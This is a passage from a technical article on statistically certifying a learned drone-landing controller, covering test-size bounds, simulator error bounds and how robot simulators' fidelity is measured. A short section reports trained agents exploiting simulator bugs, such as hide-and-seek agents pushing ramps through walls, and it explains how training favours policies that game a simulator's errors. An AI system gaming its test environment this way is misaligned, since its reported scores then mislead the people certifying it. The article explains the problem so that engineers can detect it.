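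The tester has to choose among these plans before the test starts. Suppose someone plans for 2,995 landings, sees one crash and extends the test to 4,740. A controller at the limit then gets two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Other methods, including bounds based on betting, allow a tester to look at the results along the way.

Not every measure is a yes-or-no outcome. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

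true average ≤ observed average + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for bounding the rate of rare crashes. After 2,995 perfect landings, it still allows a crash rate of up to 2.2%, and lowering that to 0.1% takes about 1.5 million perfect landings. The bound is loose because it has to hold even for scores that vary as widely as their range allows, while a crash score that is almost always 0 varies very little. The inequality works better for bounding a policy's value. On the 100-point scale, about 15,000 runs bound the value to within one point on one side. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, long enough for discounting to make the rest negligible, simulating them all takes 15 seconds at a million steps a second. Clement and colleagues use the inequality to bound how far their controller's cost differs from the conventional optimizer's over independent test episodes.

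### How many runs does a particular controller need?

A very safe controller should be quicker to certify than a borderline one. Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, make this precise for the question of whether a given policy's value exceeds a threshold. Their tester has a generative model and samples individual state-action pairs in fixed proportions ω(s, a), stopping once the answer is clear enough. They prove that as δ becomes small, any reliable test needs on average at least about T* · ln(1/δ) samples, where

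1/T* = min over q of Σ ω(s, a) · KL( p(·|s, a), q(·|s, a) )

Here p is the true table of transition probabilities, and q ranges over all tables that would reverse the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly samples from p rule out q. The number of samples needed depends on the q that is hardest to rule out. If the policy's value is far above the threshold, only a drastic change to the dynamics could reverse the answer, and a few samples are enough to rule out such a change.

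The same reasoning works for whole landings, where each sample is a crash or a success. For a controller that never crashes, ln(1/δ) divided by the KL divergence from the 0.1% limit is 2,994 landings, the same as the zero-failure number. For one that crashes in 0.05% of landings it is about 19,500, and for one that crashes in 0.09% it is about 580,000. These figures are rough guides at 95% confidence, because the theory is exact only as δ approaches zero, but they show how sharply the number of landings needed rises as the crash rate nears the limit.

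Finding the minimum over q is difficult because two tables can each reverse the answer while their average does not. Ariu and colleagues give an example with only three states. They solve the problem by treating it as planning in a "reversed" MDP, in which an adversary chooses the next states while the policy stays fixed. The resulting algorithm matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero.

For the drone, though, testing on whole landings is the better choice. The algorithm works only for finite MDPs, and the experiments used a simplified variant on MDPs with two, three or five states. The algorithm also stops only once the evidence reaches ln(1/δ) plus a correction for not knowing the transition table. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, but the correction is at least 10¹² for a deterministic policy in an MDP with a million states. Testing on whole landings needs no such correction because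 the tester never estimates the table.

### Choosing the controller with the test runs

The zero-failure bound assumes that the controller was fixed before the test, but development teams usually save many versions of a network during training, test them and keep the best. If 20 versions all have a crash rate exactly at the 0.1% limit and each gets its own 2,995-landing test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

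The standard fix is to use the union bound. The chance that any of M tests goes wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so giving each test an error allowance of 5%/M keeps the total at or below 5%. This is practical because the number of landings needed grows only logarithmically as the allowance shrinks. A hundred candidates need 7,598 crash-free landings each, and a million need 16,803 each.

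All the candidates can even be tested on the same landings, but this takes more than replaying recorded runs. A run recorded under one policy is little help in evaluating another, because the two soon choose different actions. Testing every policy separately makes the number of runs needed proportional to the number of policies. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng instead use trajectory trees, each of which holds one sampled outcome for each action at every step. (A POMDP is an MDP whose controller sees only part of the state, as the landing network does.) Any deterministic policy follows a single path through each tree, so one set of trees can be used to evaluate all the policies. The number of trees needed to estimate every policy's value to within ε grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. For an infinite class with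 two actions, it grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions.

With two actions and 100 steps, each tree has about 10³⁰ nodes, but a program only has to build the branches that the policies being compared reach.

Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, replaced the tree with a list of random numbers. Most simulators draw gusts and sensor noise from a random number generator. If the tester fixes the starting state and all the random numbers in advance, the result is a scenario, in which each deterministic policy has one definite outcome. The number of scenarios needed to score a whole class of policies grows polynomially with the horizon. In one experiment, they used only 30 scenarios to train controllers to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. They repeated the training ten times and tested each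 controller on 50 new rides, and all 500 rides reached the goal. Learning this from 30 scenarios is impressive, but 50 successful rides show only that one controller's failure rate is below about 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

A policy search can also overfit to fixed scenarios. Ng and Jordan give an extreme example in which each policy always takes one particular action. Every action gains 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so every policy is worth 0 on average. But the simulator uses different random numbers for each action to decide whether it gains or loses. With infinitely many actions, some action wins in every scenario on the list, however long the list is. A policy search would pick that action and give it a perfect score. A drone that has learned the particular gusts in its test scenarios would be overfitted in the same way. To exclude such cases, Ng and Jordan assume that the dynamics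 and rewards change smoothly and that the policies can produce only a limited variety of motions. A crash penalty is not smooth, though they note that other conditions can cover some rewards that change abruptly.

A real network has finitely many possible settings, so the union bound applies even without smoothness. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions. If one of them, however it was chosen, lands safely in all of about 222 million fixed scenarios, its crash rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Running through the scenarios once would take about six hours at a million steps a second.

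### When one set of runs has to do both jobs

Compression bounds give a better price when training has depended on only a few of the scenarios. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to train almost any controller so that such a bound applies. The method starts with N scenarios, an initial controller and an empty training set. It runs the controller on every scenario outside the training set, moves the one with the worst violation into the set and retrains. When the controller succeeds in all the remaining scenarios, the method stops. If the training set then holds k scenarios, the bound ε on the failure rate solves

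(δ/N) · Σ C(m, k)/C(N, k) · (1−ε)^−(N−m) = 1

where m runs from k to N−1 and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The unused scenarios work much like a test set, and the formula charges for having used them to decide which scenarios to train on.

For the drone, the planning bound requires considerably more scenarios than a plain test. An existing network can serve as the initial controller if its earlier training used none of the N scenarios. If it succeeds in all of them, k is 0 and certification takes about 4,510 scenarios, compared with 2,995 in a plain test. If the method has to train on ten scenarios first, it needs about 21,800 in all. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) constructs a case in which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ, so the difference is not just due to a loose proof. Any improvement would need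 to assume more than the property the bound relies on, which is that deleting unused scenarios would not change which ones the method selects.

Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, applied the method to another landing problem, a spacecraft descending on its engines under uncertain gravity. Using 600 simulated descents for both design and certification, they bounded the chance of violating the specification at 4.9%. Their design method on its own, which uses a simplified model, underestimated the violation rate by about a factor of two. By comparison, 600 fresh descents without a violation would give a bound of 0.5% at 95% confidence, or 2.3% at 99.9999%.

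Reusing runs makes sense when each one takes a lot of time or money, as with real flights or a detailed simulator that needs an hour per landing. With a fast simulator, it is better to train and select networks by any method that works, then test only the finalist on newly drawn landings. If the finalist fails and the team tries again with an improved network, it has to split the 5% error allowance across the attempts. One simple scheme allows 2.5% on the first attempt and halves the allowance on each later one. The third attempt then needs 5,073 crash-free landings, which take half a second in total to simulate.

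### How close is the controller to the best possible?

Certifying that a controller is near-optimal requires a lower bound on its value, which a test provides, and an upper bound on the value any policy could achieve. If the controller's value is at least 97 and no policy can exceed 98, the controller is within one point of optimal, however it was trained.

No controller can crash in fewer than 0% of landings, so one that crashes in fewer than 0.1% is within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible crash rate. Near-optimality has to be shown separately only for measures such as energy or time, where the best possible value isn't obvious.

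In one important class of problems, it has an exact formula. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, applies when the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squares. The lowest possible cost from a starting state x₀ is x₀ᵀPx₀, where the matrix P solves a standard equation. Bin Mohaya and colleagues use this to measure how far each run of their transformer is from optimal. If e_t is the difference between the network's command and the optimal one at step t, then over τ steps

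cost = x₀ᵀPx₀ − x_τᵀPx_τ + Σ e_tᵀWe_t

with a known weight matrix W. The middle term is what an optimal controller would still have to spend from the final state. The last sum is therefore the price of the network's errors, and dividing it by x₀ᵀPx₀ gives the relative excess.

For each of 28 simulated systems, they ran the network 200 times and took the largest excess cost as the threshold. They then counted how many of 1,000 new runs exceeded it. They used separate runs because a threshold chosen from the test runs would be biased. At 95% confidence for each system, the chance of exceeding the threshold was at most 3.1%. Using a union bound to make the 95% confidence hold for all 28 systems together raised this limit only to 3.8%. Twenty systems had thresholds below 10% excess cost, and the lowest was 0.0005%. For an inverted pendulum, which was not in the original training set, the threshold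 was 1,100%, so its certificate allows a cost of up to twelve times the optimum. All the certificates cover only 500 steps.

A landing drone is not linear once it tilts steeply or its motors reach full thrust, so this formula doesn't apply. For general problems, information relaxation can supply the missing bound. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) credits the method to Brown, Smith and Sun and, independently, to Rogers. The method samples a scenario, reveals all its future gusts at the start and finds the best sequence of commands in hindsight. Extra information can't reduce the best achievable value, so the average of these hindsight values over many scenarios estimates an upper bound on it. The tester compares that estimate with the controller's simulated value. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) explains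 that a small gap shows the controller is close to optimal.

A large gap may only mean that hindsight is very valuable. Suppose a game pays 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss. A player with hindsight always wins, so the bound is 1, but the best real strategy averages 0.5. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes how to correct for this with a penalty for using future information. The penalty must not lower the average score of a policy that lacks this information, a condition that *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) calls dual feasibility. In the coin game, the penalty can be the actual payoff minus its expected value of 0.5. It averages zero for a player without hindsight and lowers the score of a player with hindsight by 0.5, so the bound falls to exactly 0.5. In an MDP, the usual penalty compares an estimate of the next state's value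 with its average over all possible next states. A poor estimate loosens the bound but doesn't make it false, so a trained network's own value estimates can be used.

The optimization is the hard part for a drone. The bound is valid only if the tester finds the best sequence in each scenario, or something provably at least as good. An ordinary search over 100 steps of continuous commands may stop at a good sequence that isn't the best, which could make the upper bound too low.

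The tester can also use hindsight to show that a task is impossible. If the tester can prove that in 0.5% of scenarios no sequence of commands avoids a crash, even with every gust known in advance, then no controller can meet the 0.1% limit under those conditions. More training would not help, and the operator would have to change the drone or restrict the wind conditions it flies in.

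## How far can a small simulator error move the result?

With an exact simulator, 2,995 crash-free landings would be enough for the operator. No simulator is exact, and even small errors can add up over the 100 steps of a landing. In the worst case, an error of 0.1% per step can change the crash rate by almost ten percentage points.

### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the Simulation Lemma, which Kearns and Singh named in 2002 when they proved its first version. It compares one policy in two MDPs that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The policy's values in the two MDPs differ by at most ε if each transition probability in the simulator is accurate to within about (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter, and G is the largest total reward over those steps. With a million states and ε = 1 on the 100-point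 scale, the guarantee requires each probability to be accurate to better than 10⁻²¹, ignoring constants.

Later versions use total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that in every state, the simulator's distribution for the next state is within a distance η of the true one. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both MDPs, the usual form of the lemma is

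|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γη/(1−γ)²

The number of states no longer appears in the bound. But for γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 99. Values always lie between 0 and 100, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace this weakness to the proof's counting a new error of η at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong. At 1% per step, the total exceeds 100% after 100 steps, which is impossible for a probability.

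They track the overlap between the two distributions instead. To find it, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add these up. The result is 1 minus the TV distance. One can picture a real and a simulated landing flown side by side, sharing their luck as far as possible. While they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1−η. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1−η)^t, and a pair that has separated cannot separate a second time. Assuming the worst about every separated pair gives

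|V_real − V_sim| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−η))

In the example this is 100 − 50.25, or about 50.

A two-state example shows that this bound is the tightest possible. In the simulator, the first state gives a reward of 1 per step and always returns to itself, so its value is 100. In reality, each step also has a 1% chance of leading to the second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. This lowers the first state's value to 50.25, and the difference between the two values equals the bound exactly. A drone simulator would have this flaw if it left out a kind of gust that has a 1% chance of wrecking the drone at each step.

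The improvement matters mainly when errors are large. At η = 0.01%, the old bound allows a value error of 0.99 points and the new one allows 0.98. Certification needs errors at least this small, so the new bound hardly makes it easier.

A policy optimised in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error bound, because the simulator's estimate may be too low for the best policy by the full bound and too high for the chosen one by the same amount. At η = 1%, the loss could reach 99.5 points out of 100, and keeping it below one point requires an η of about 0.005%. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument and splits each of the two errors into a part from predicting the wrong payoff in a given state and a part from being wrong about which state the system has reached. The doubling applies only to claims that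 a policy is near-optimal. The single bound is enough for the crash rate of a finished controller, however it was trained.

### A landing of 100 steps

The overlap argument also works for crash probabilities, without discounting. The drone's state at step 100 shows whether it crashed, so a real and a simulated landing that are still together at that point have the same outcome. Therefore

|p_test − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1−η)^100

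With a per-step error of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 9.5 percentage points, 95 times the operator's limit. A drone that never crashes in simulation could still crash in one out of eleven real landings.

Suppose the operator splits the 0.1% allowance equally between simulator error and sampling error, leaving distribution shift aside. The sampling half is easy to meet, since the zero-failure bound requires 5,990 crash-free simulated landings, which take less than a second to run. Keeping simulator error within its half requires a per-step error of about 0.0005% in every state.

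### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An engineer may object that real errors are nothing like those in the two-state example, where every error leads to disaster. Some real errors occur where little is at stake, some cancel out, and a good controller corrects for many of the rest.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, tested a related error bound in 525 small systems with deterministic dynamics. In the median case, the bound was about 65 times larger than the actual error, but in the worst case, the actual error reached 99.95% of the bound. A tester who divided the bound by 65 to correct for its pessimism would underestimate the error in about half of these systems.

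Using more information about where the errors occur is safer. Jamieson states the simulation lemma as an exact identity, which can be applied to the crash probability. Each state that a simulated landing visits contributes the drone's average real crash risk after one real step minus its average real crash risk after one simulated step. The sum of these differences over a landing, averaged over simulated landings, is exactly p_test − p_sim.

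This means that errors in states that the controller never visits in the simulator don't count, so the gap is at most the total TV error along an average simulated landing. If the simulator were perfect except in the last ten steps, where air flows differently close to the ground, the allowed error in each of those steps would rise from 0.0005% to 0.005%. Errors also count only if they move the drone between states with different crash risks. Misplacing it sideways by a centimetre at a height of two metres probably has almost no effect on the risk.

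However, the identity uses real crash risks, which nobody knows before the real tests. The averaging also ties the result to one controller, because another controller would visit different states. For a policy optimised in the simulator, the near-optimality bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) averages the error over the states that policy visits and over the states the truly best policy would visit. An engineer can log the first set but usually doesn't know the second.

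The flight data used to check the simulator may also come from different situations than the ones the controller encounters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) accounts for this with a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the data contain it. The bound is κ times the simulator's average error on the data. If hard braking near the ground makes up 10% of the controller's steps but only 0.1% of the recorded flight time, κ is at least 100. If the data contain no such braking, the bound gives no guarantee.

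### When a millimetre counts as a total error

Total variation works badly for physical systems that are nearly deterministic. Suppose neither the simulator nor reality has any randomness, and the simulator puts the drone one millimetre too high at the next step. The two predictions don't overlap, so their TV distance is 1, as it would be for any nonzero offset. If gusts spread the next height with a standard deviation of one centimetre in both, the TV distance for the one-millimetre offset falls only to about 4%. Reducing it to 0.0005% would require an offset of about 0.0001 millimetres.

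*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the Wasserstein distance is better suited to predictions that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the misplaced drone, it is one millimetre, with or without gusts.

Converting a position error into a change in crash rate requires a further assumption, Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. Suppose that moving the drone by a millimetre never changes its crash risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. An error of one millimetre at each of 100 steps can then change the crash rate by at most one percentage point. An error of 0.05 millimetres at each step can change it by at most 0.05 points, which is the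 operator's budget. That 0.05-millimetre error is 400 times the offset that total variation allowed in the example with gusts. But the assumption is least likely to hold near the ground, where a small change in speed can sharply increase the crash risk.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same tools to study how errors grow over many steps. If each step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of up to K, a one-step error of w grows after n steps to at most

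w(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

If w is one millimetre and n is 100, this comes to just under one centimetre when K is 0.9, 10 centimetres when K is 1, and 2.6 metres when K is 1.05.

The effect of a simulator error therefore depends largely on whether the controller damps the resulting errors. The bound of Timor and colleagues is calculated as if every reaction by the controller made errors larger, although a good controller reacts to make them smaller. The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the physics and L_π that of the controller. If L_f is 1 and γ is 0.99, L_π has to be below about 0.01, so the controller can hardly react to the drone's state at all. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses a single factor for the system and controller together. If that factor is below 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive,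 and the bound can be far smaller.

The growth of errors also makes one-step accuracy a poor guide to long runs. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second. The published recipe trains the network on its own predictions over eight steps. A version trained only on single steps was more accurate than the published one at one step but had 2.6 times the error after 100 steps. In another test, Singh set the smallest 30% of a network's weights to zero. The network kept 90% of its original advantage over a no-change forecast at one step but only 39% at 100 steps.

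### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

A policy's simulated score is its real score plus the simulator's error for that policy. Training picks the policy with the highest simulated score, so it favours policies whose simulated scores are too high.

Suppose that 1,000 controllers all crash in 1% of real landings, and that simulator errors shift their simulated crash rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The controller with the lowest simulated rate will typically show about 0.03%. It would probably pass a test for the 0.1% limit, even though its real crash rate is ten times that limit. Fresh test runs solve overfitting to a fixed set of scenarios, but they do not help here because they come from the same simulator and contain the same error.

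Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies the case where one model is used both to choose a policy and to score it. In its simulations, two kinds of statistical model gave moderately inflated scores and a third gave extremely inflated ones. Refitting the models on resampled data did not reliably remove the bias.

Training a neural network allows much more freedom than choosing among 1,000 fixed controllers, because training can adapt the network to a particular flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to send them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to get around the hiders'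 forts by surfing on boxes, which also relied on a bug. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for research, reports that policies also exploited simulator inaccuracies in its early transfer experiments.

In an audit, Singh trained walking policies inside learned simulators and tested them in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. The policies from every simulator that Singh had trained from scratch fell or stood still in that test. The published recording of the robot contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, so a simulator trained only on it has no falls to learn from.

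Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them still produced policies that failed. These results show only how policies transfer from one simulator to another, because Singh used no real robot, which would add further differences.

### Training the simulator against its own exploiters

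Dann and colleagues argue that the usual goal for a learned simulator, low average prediction error, is the wrong one. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy can learn to visit again and again. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ that minimises the largest gap any policy can produce between it and the real system M:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

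Searching directly for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and the real system is too hard. Dann and colleagues therefore define an "Error-MDP", in which an agent acts in the real system and its reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error, measured by Wasserstein distance. They prove that no policy's value can differ between the two systems by more than γL_v times the highest total reward in the Error-MDP, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of the values. Standard reinforcement learning can search for a policy that earns this reward. The engineer then collects data from the states this policy visits, retrains the simulator and repeats.

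In a small navigation task, a strong downward wind blew in and around a gap in a wall, and the initial random data rarely covered that area. The method identified the area as a region of high error and took most of its next samples there. On five larger control tasks, the training data under-represented contacts, joint limits and other abrupt dynamics. The method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum task, however, its average error over all states increased.

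Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. On four tasks, these policies came close to the best possible real score, while policies from an ordinary learned simulator failed on three. The "real" system in this experiment was also a simulator, MuJoCo, and each method used a million steps in it. For the drone, that would be about nine hours of flight, much of it spent looking for conditions that the learned simulator gets wrong. The method makes policies less likely to exploit simulator errors, but certification still requires a number for the remaining error.

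### Bounding the gap with measurements

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, estimate a bound on the simulator's error by sampling. They put the real system in a random state, give it a random command and record how far the result is from the model's prediction. After N such trials, they take the largest discrepancy, Λ. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, they can say with confidence 1−(1−ε)^N that a new discrepancy from the same distribution has a probability of at least 1−ε of being no larger than Λ. They then add a random disturbance of up to Λ to every simulated step and test the controller in this noisier simulator.

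They tried this on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small mobile robots, and on a four-legged robot, using the same simple model of position and heading for both. On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a Λ of 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of discrepancies at 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a Λ that covers 97%. The chosen controllers passed 300 runs in the noisier simulator, enough to show a success rate of at least 99%. They then succeeded in all 40 tests on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. The 40 Robotarium successes are encouraging, but on their own they only show that the failure rate is below about 7%.

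The guarantee on Λ covers a single step. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, the union bound allows up to a 50% chance that at least one step in a 100-step run does. The samples also come from random states and commands, whereas the states a controller reaches depend on its own actions. The noisier simulator draws a new disturbance at each step, so the disturbances partly cancel. A steady crosswind pushes the same way at every step, so its effect over 100 steps can be about ten times as large.

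For the drone, the chance of exceeding Λ would have to be about 0.0005% per step to fit within the same half of the allowance. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 600,000 real one-step comparisons. Without any simulator, 2,995 crash-free real landings would certify the drone under the test conditions, and they contain half as many steps.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace the single number Λ with a function that gives a separate limit for each state and command. A controller then has to be conservative only where the model is inaccurate. To find the function, they lay a fine grid over the states and run the more detailed system many times from each grid point with each command. They then fit a function that lies above the average discrepancy for every grid point and command, with added margins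 for sampling error and for the states between grid points. These margins assume that the variance is bounded and the dynamics are Lipschitz, with constants that they estimate from data.

One test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from the same group's earlier method, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, which puts its collision rate from there below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The theorem gives 95.95% confidence that the gap function is valid for the TurtleBot, and 93.8% for a second example, a pendulum. The guarantee covers only the average path, so individual runs can still fail even if the gap function is valid.

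The detailed system in both examples was another simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They leave measuring the gap on real hardware to future work. Collecting the data took 0.4 hours for the pendulum, whose state has two numbers, and 8.7 hours for the TurtleBot, whose state has three. The drone's state has at least twelve, so a grid of this kind would be impractical even in simulation.

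## How is the fidelity of a simulator measured?

Engineers mostly measure fidelity by running the same controllers in the simulator and in reality and checking how well the results agree, because bounds on how per-step errors add up are usually too loose to be very informative about a particular controller. Most published comparisons concern robot arms that move household objects. The agreement is often good enough to pick the better of two controllers, but far from good enough to show that either fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

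### Three levels of agreement

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality at three levels. At the component level, they check individual parts, for example whether a simulated motor produces the thrust measured on the real motor. At the trajectory level, they compare whole runs, such as the path a drone takes under a given series of commands. At the score level, they compare only how often each controller succeeds in simulation and in reality.

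Passing at one level doesn't guarantee passing at the next. Accurate components can still produce a wrong trajectory, because small errors build up over a run. Scores can also be wrong even when trajectories pass their check, because engineers often check trajectories by replaying recorded commands. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports replaying about 500 real trajectories for each of three tasks in simulation, with 96.5–98.8% succeeding. A replay tests the simulated arm and objects, but a controller chooses its own commands from the images it receives, and it may choose differently when those images are rendered.

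Real and simulated scores can also agree when the trajectories differ. In *X2Real* (2026), a controller put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it did so differently in simulation than in reality. Two errors can also cancel out. If a drone simulator makes the motors too weak and the cushion of air near the ground too strong, its crash rate may be right for one drone but wrong once the operator adds a heavier battery.

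### Measuring agreement between scores

Suppose that n controllers have simulated success rates sᵢ and real success rates Rᵢ. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² )

where s̄ and R̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the controllers' ranks, so it depends only on their order.

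Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that a little noise can change Pearson's r drastically when the controllers are about equally good. They also note that Spearman's correlation treats a mix-up between two nearly equal controllers the same as one between a good and a bad controller. They propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) instead. For each controller i, it takes the largest difference in real performance, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, over all controllers j that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to i, or 0 if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all n controllers, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

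The following invented example compares two simulators on four landing controllers.

| Controller | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| B | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.7% |
| C | 99.0% | 99.90% | 98.9% |
| D | 96.0% | 99.60% | 96.1% |

In Simulator 1, each controller crashes at exactly a tenth of its real rate. Both of the simulator's correlations are 1 and its MMRV is 0, which are perfect scores. Yet A crashes in only 0.02% of simulated landings and B in 0.05%, so both would pass the operator's 0.1% limit, although their real crash rates are two and five times that limit. Simulator 2 puts A and B in the wrong order. Its Spearman correlation is 0.8 and its MMRV is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.15 percentage points, or 0.0015, but all four controllers correctly fail the limit in it.

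Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing a controller but dangerous for certifying it. None of the three measures can reveal this danger, because multiplying every simulated rate by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change Pearson's r, and distortions that preserve the order don't change the rank measures. An operator who must compare a rate with a threshold needs to know how far the simulated rates are from the real ones.

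A high r can be weak evidence even for choosing between controllers. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculates how much real success one could lose by trusting a simulator's top choice. In one published comparison of four controllers, r was 0.971, which still allows a loss of about 30 percentage points per task. The MMRV of 0.014 limits the loss to 2.8 points if the simulator has a single top choice. If that choice is really worse than the best controller by d, both have a violation of at least d, so the MMRV for n controllers is at least 2d/n.

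### Early robot studies

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether the navigation simulator Habitat predicts how a small wheeled robot performs. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles into the simulator. Nine trained networks then attempted the same 15 routes in the real room and in the simulator, three times each. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

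With the simulator settings used in a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stopped, and the networks had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut.

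Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination, which had no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. Adding noise made the scores less predictive, even though the noise model was based on motion-capture measurements. The 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the settings using the same nine networks and the same room that they used to measure the correlation.

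Li and colleagues addressed the harder problem of robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing controllers trained on real recordings. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto the objects, and adjusted the simulated arm's joint settings until replayed commands reproduced the recorded motion. For six controllers picking up a drink can, r was 0.976 and the MMRV was 0.031. With two less accurate joint settings, the MMRV rose to 0.070 and 0.100, so errors in the arm's simulated trajectory affected the ranking of the controllers.

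Errors in the objects' physical properties mattered much less. Changing the can's mass, the gripper's friction or the friction in a cabinet's joints altered success rates by up to 15% but barely changed the rankings. That is reassuring for someone comparing controllers, but a change of a few percentage points would decide the result for an operator with a 0.1% limit.

Li and colleagues also repeated the can test in a second physics engine, with randomized backgrounds and lighting instead of the matched images. The correlation was 0.973, but the three best controllers succeeded in 76–92% of real trials and only 38–44% of simulated ones. They say they want to reproduce relative performance, not exact rates.

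### Fidelity depends on the controller

One fidelity score can't cover every controller, because a simulator can greatly underestimate one controller's success rate and greatly overestimate another's on the same task. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), a separate group, tested SIMPLER in *AutoEval* by running six controllers 50 times per task on a real arm and in simulation. In closing a drawer, the controller OpenVLA succeeded in 46 real trials but only 2 simulated ones, while SuSIE succeeded in 13 real trials and 41 simulated ones.

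A simulator can also underestimate a controller's success on one task and overestimate it on another. Open-π₀ moved a toy eggplant into a sink in 47 real trials and 6 simulated ones, but into a basket in 7 real trials and 45 simulated ones.

Controllers differ in which details of the scene they rely on. In SIMPLER, a controller called Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the adjusted versions of the arm. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to zero, while that of a less sensitive controller, RT-1-X, fell from 76% to 52%.

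For the landing drone, a simulator validated on last year's controller may therefore be inaccurate for this year's, even if the simulator hasn't changed. The new network may respond to shadows or image noise that the old one ignored.

### Newer comparisons

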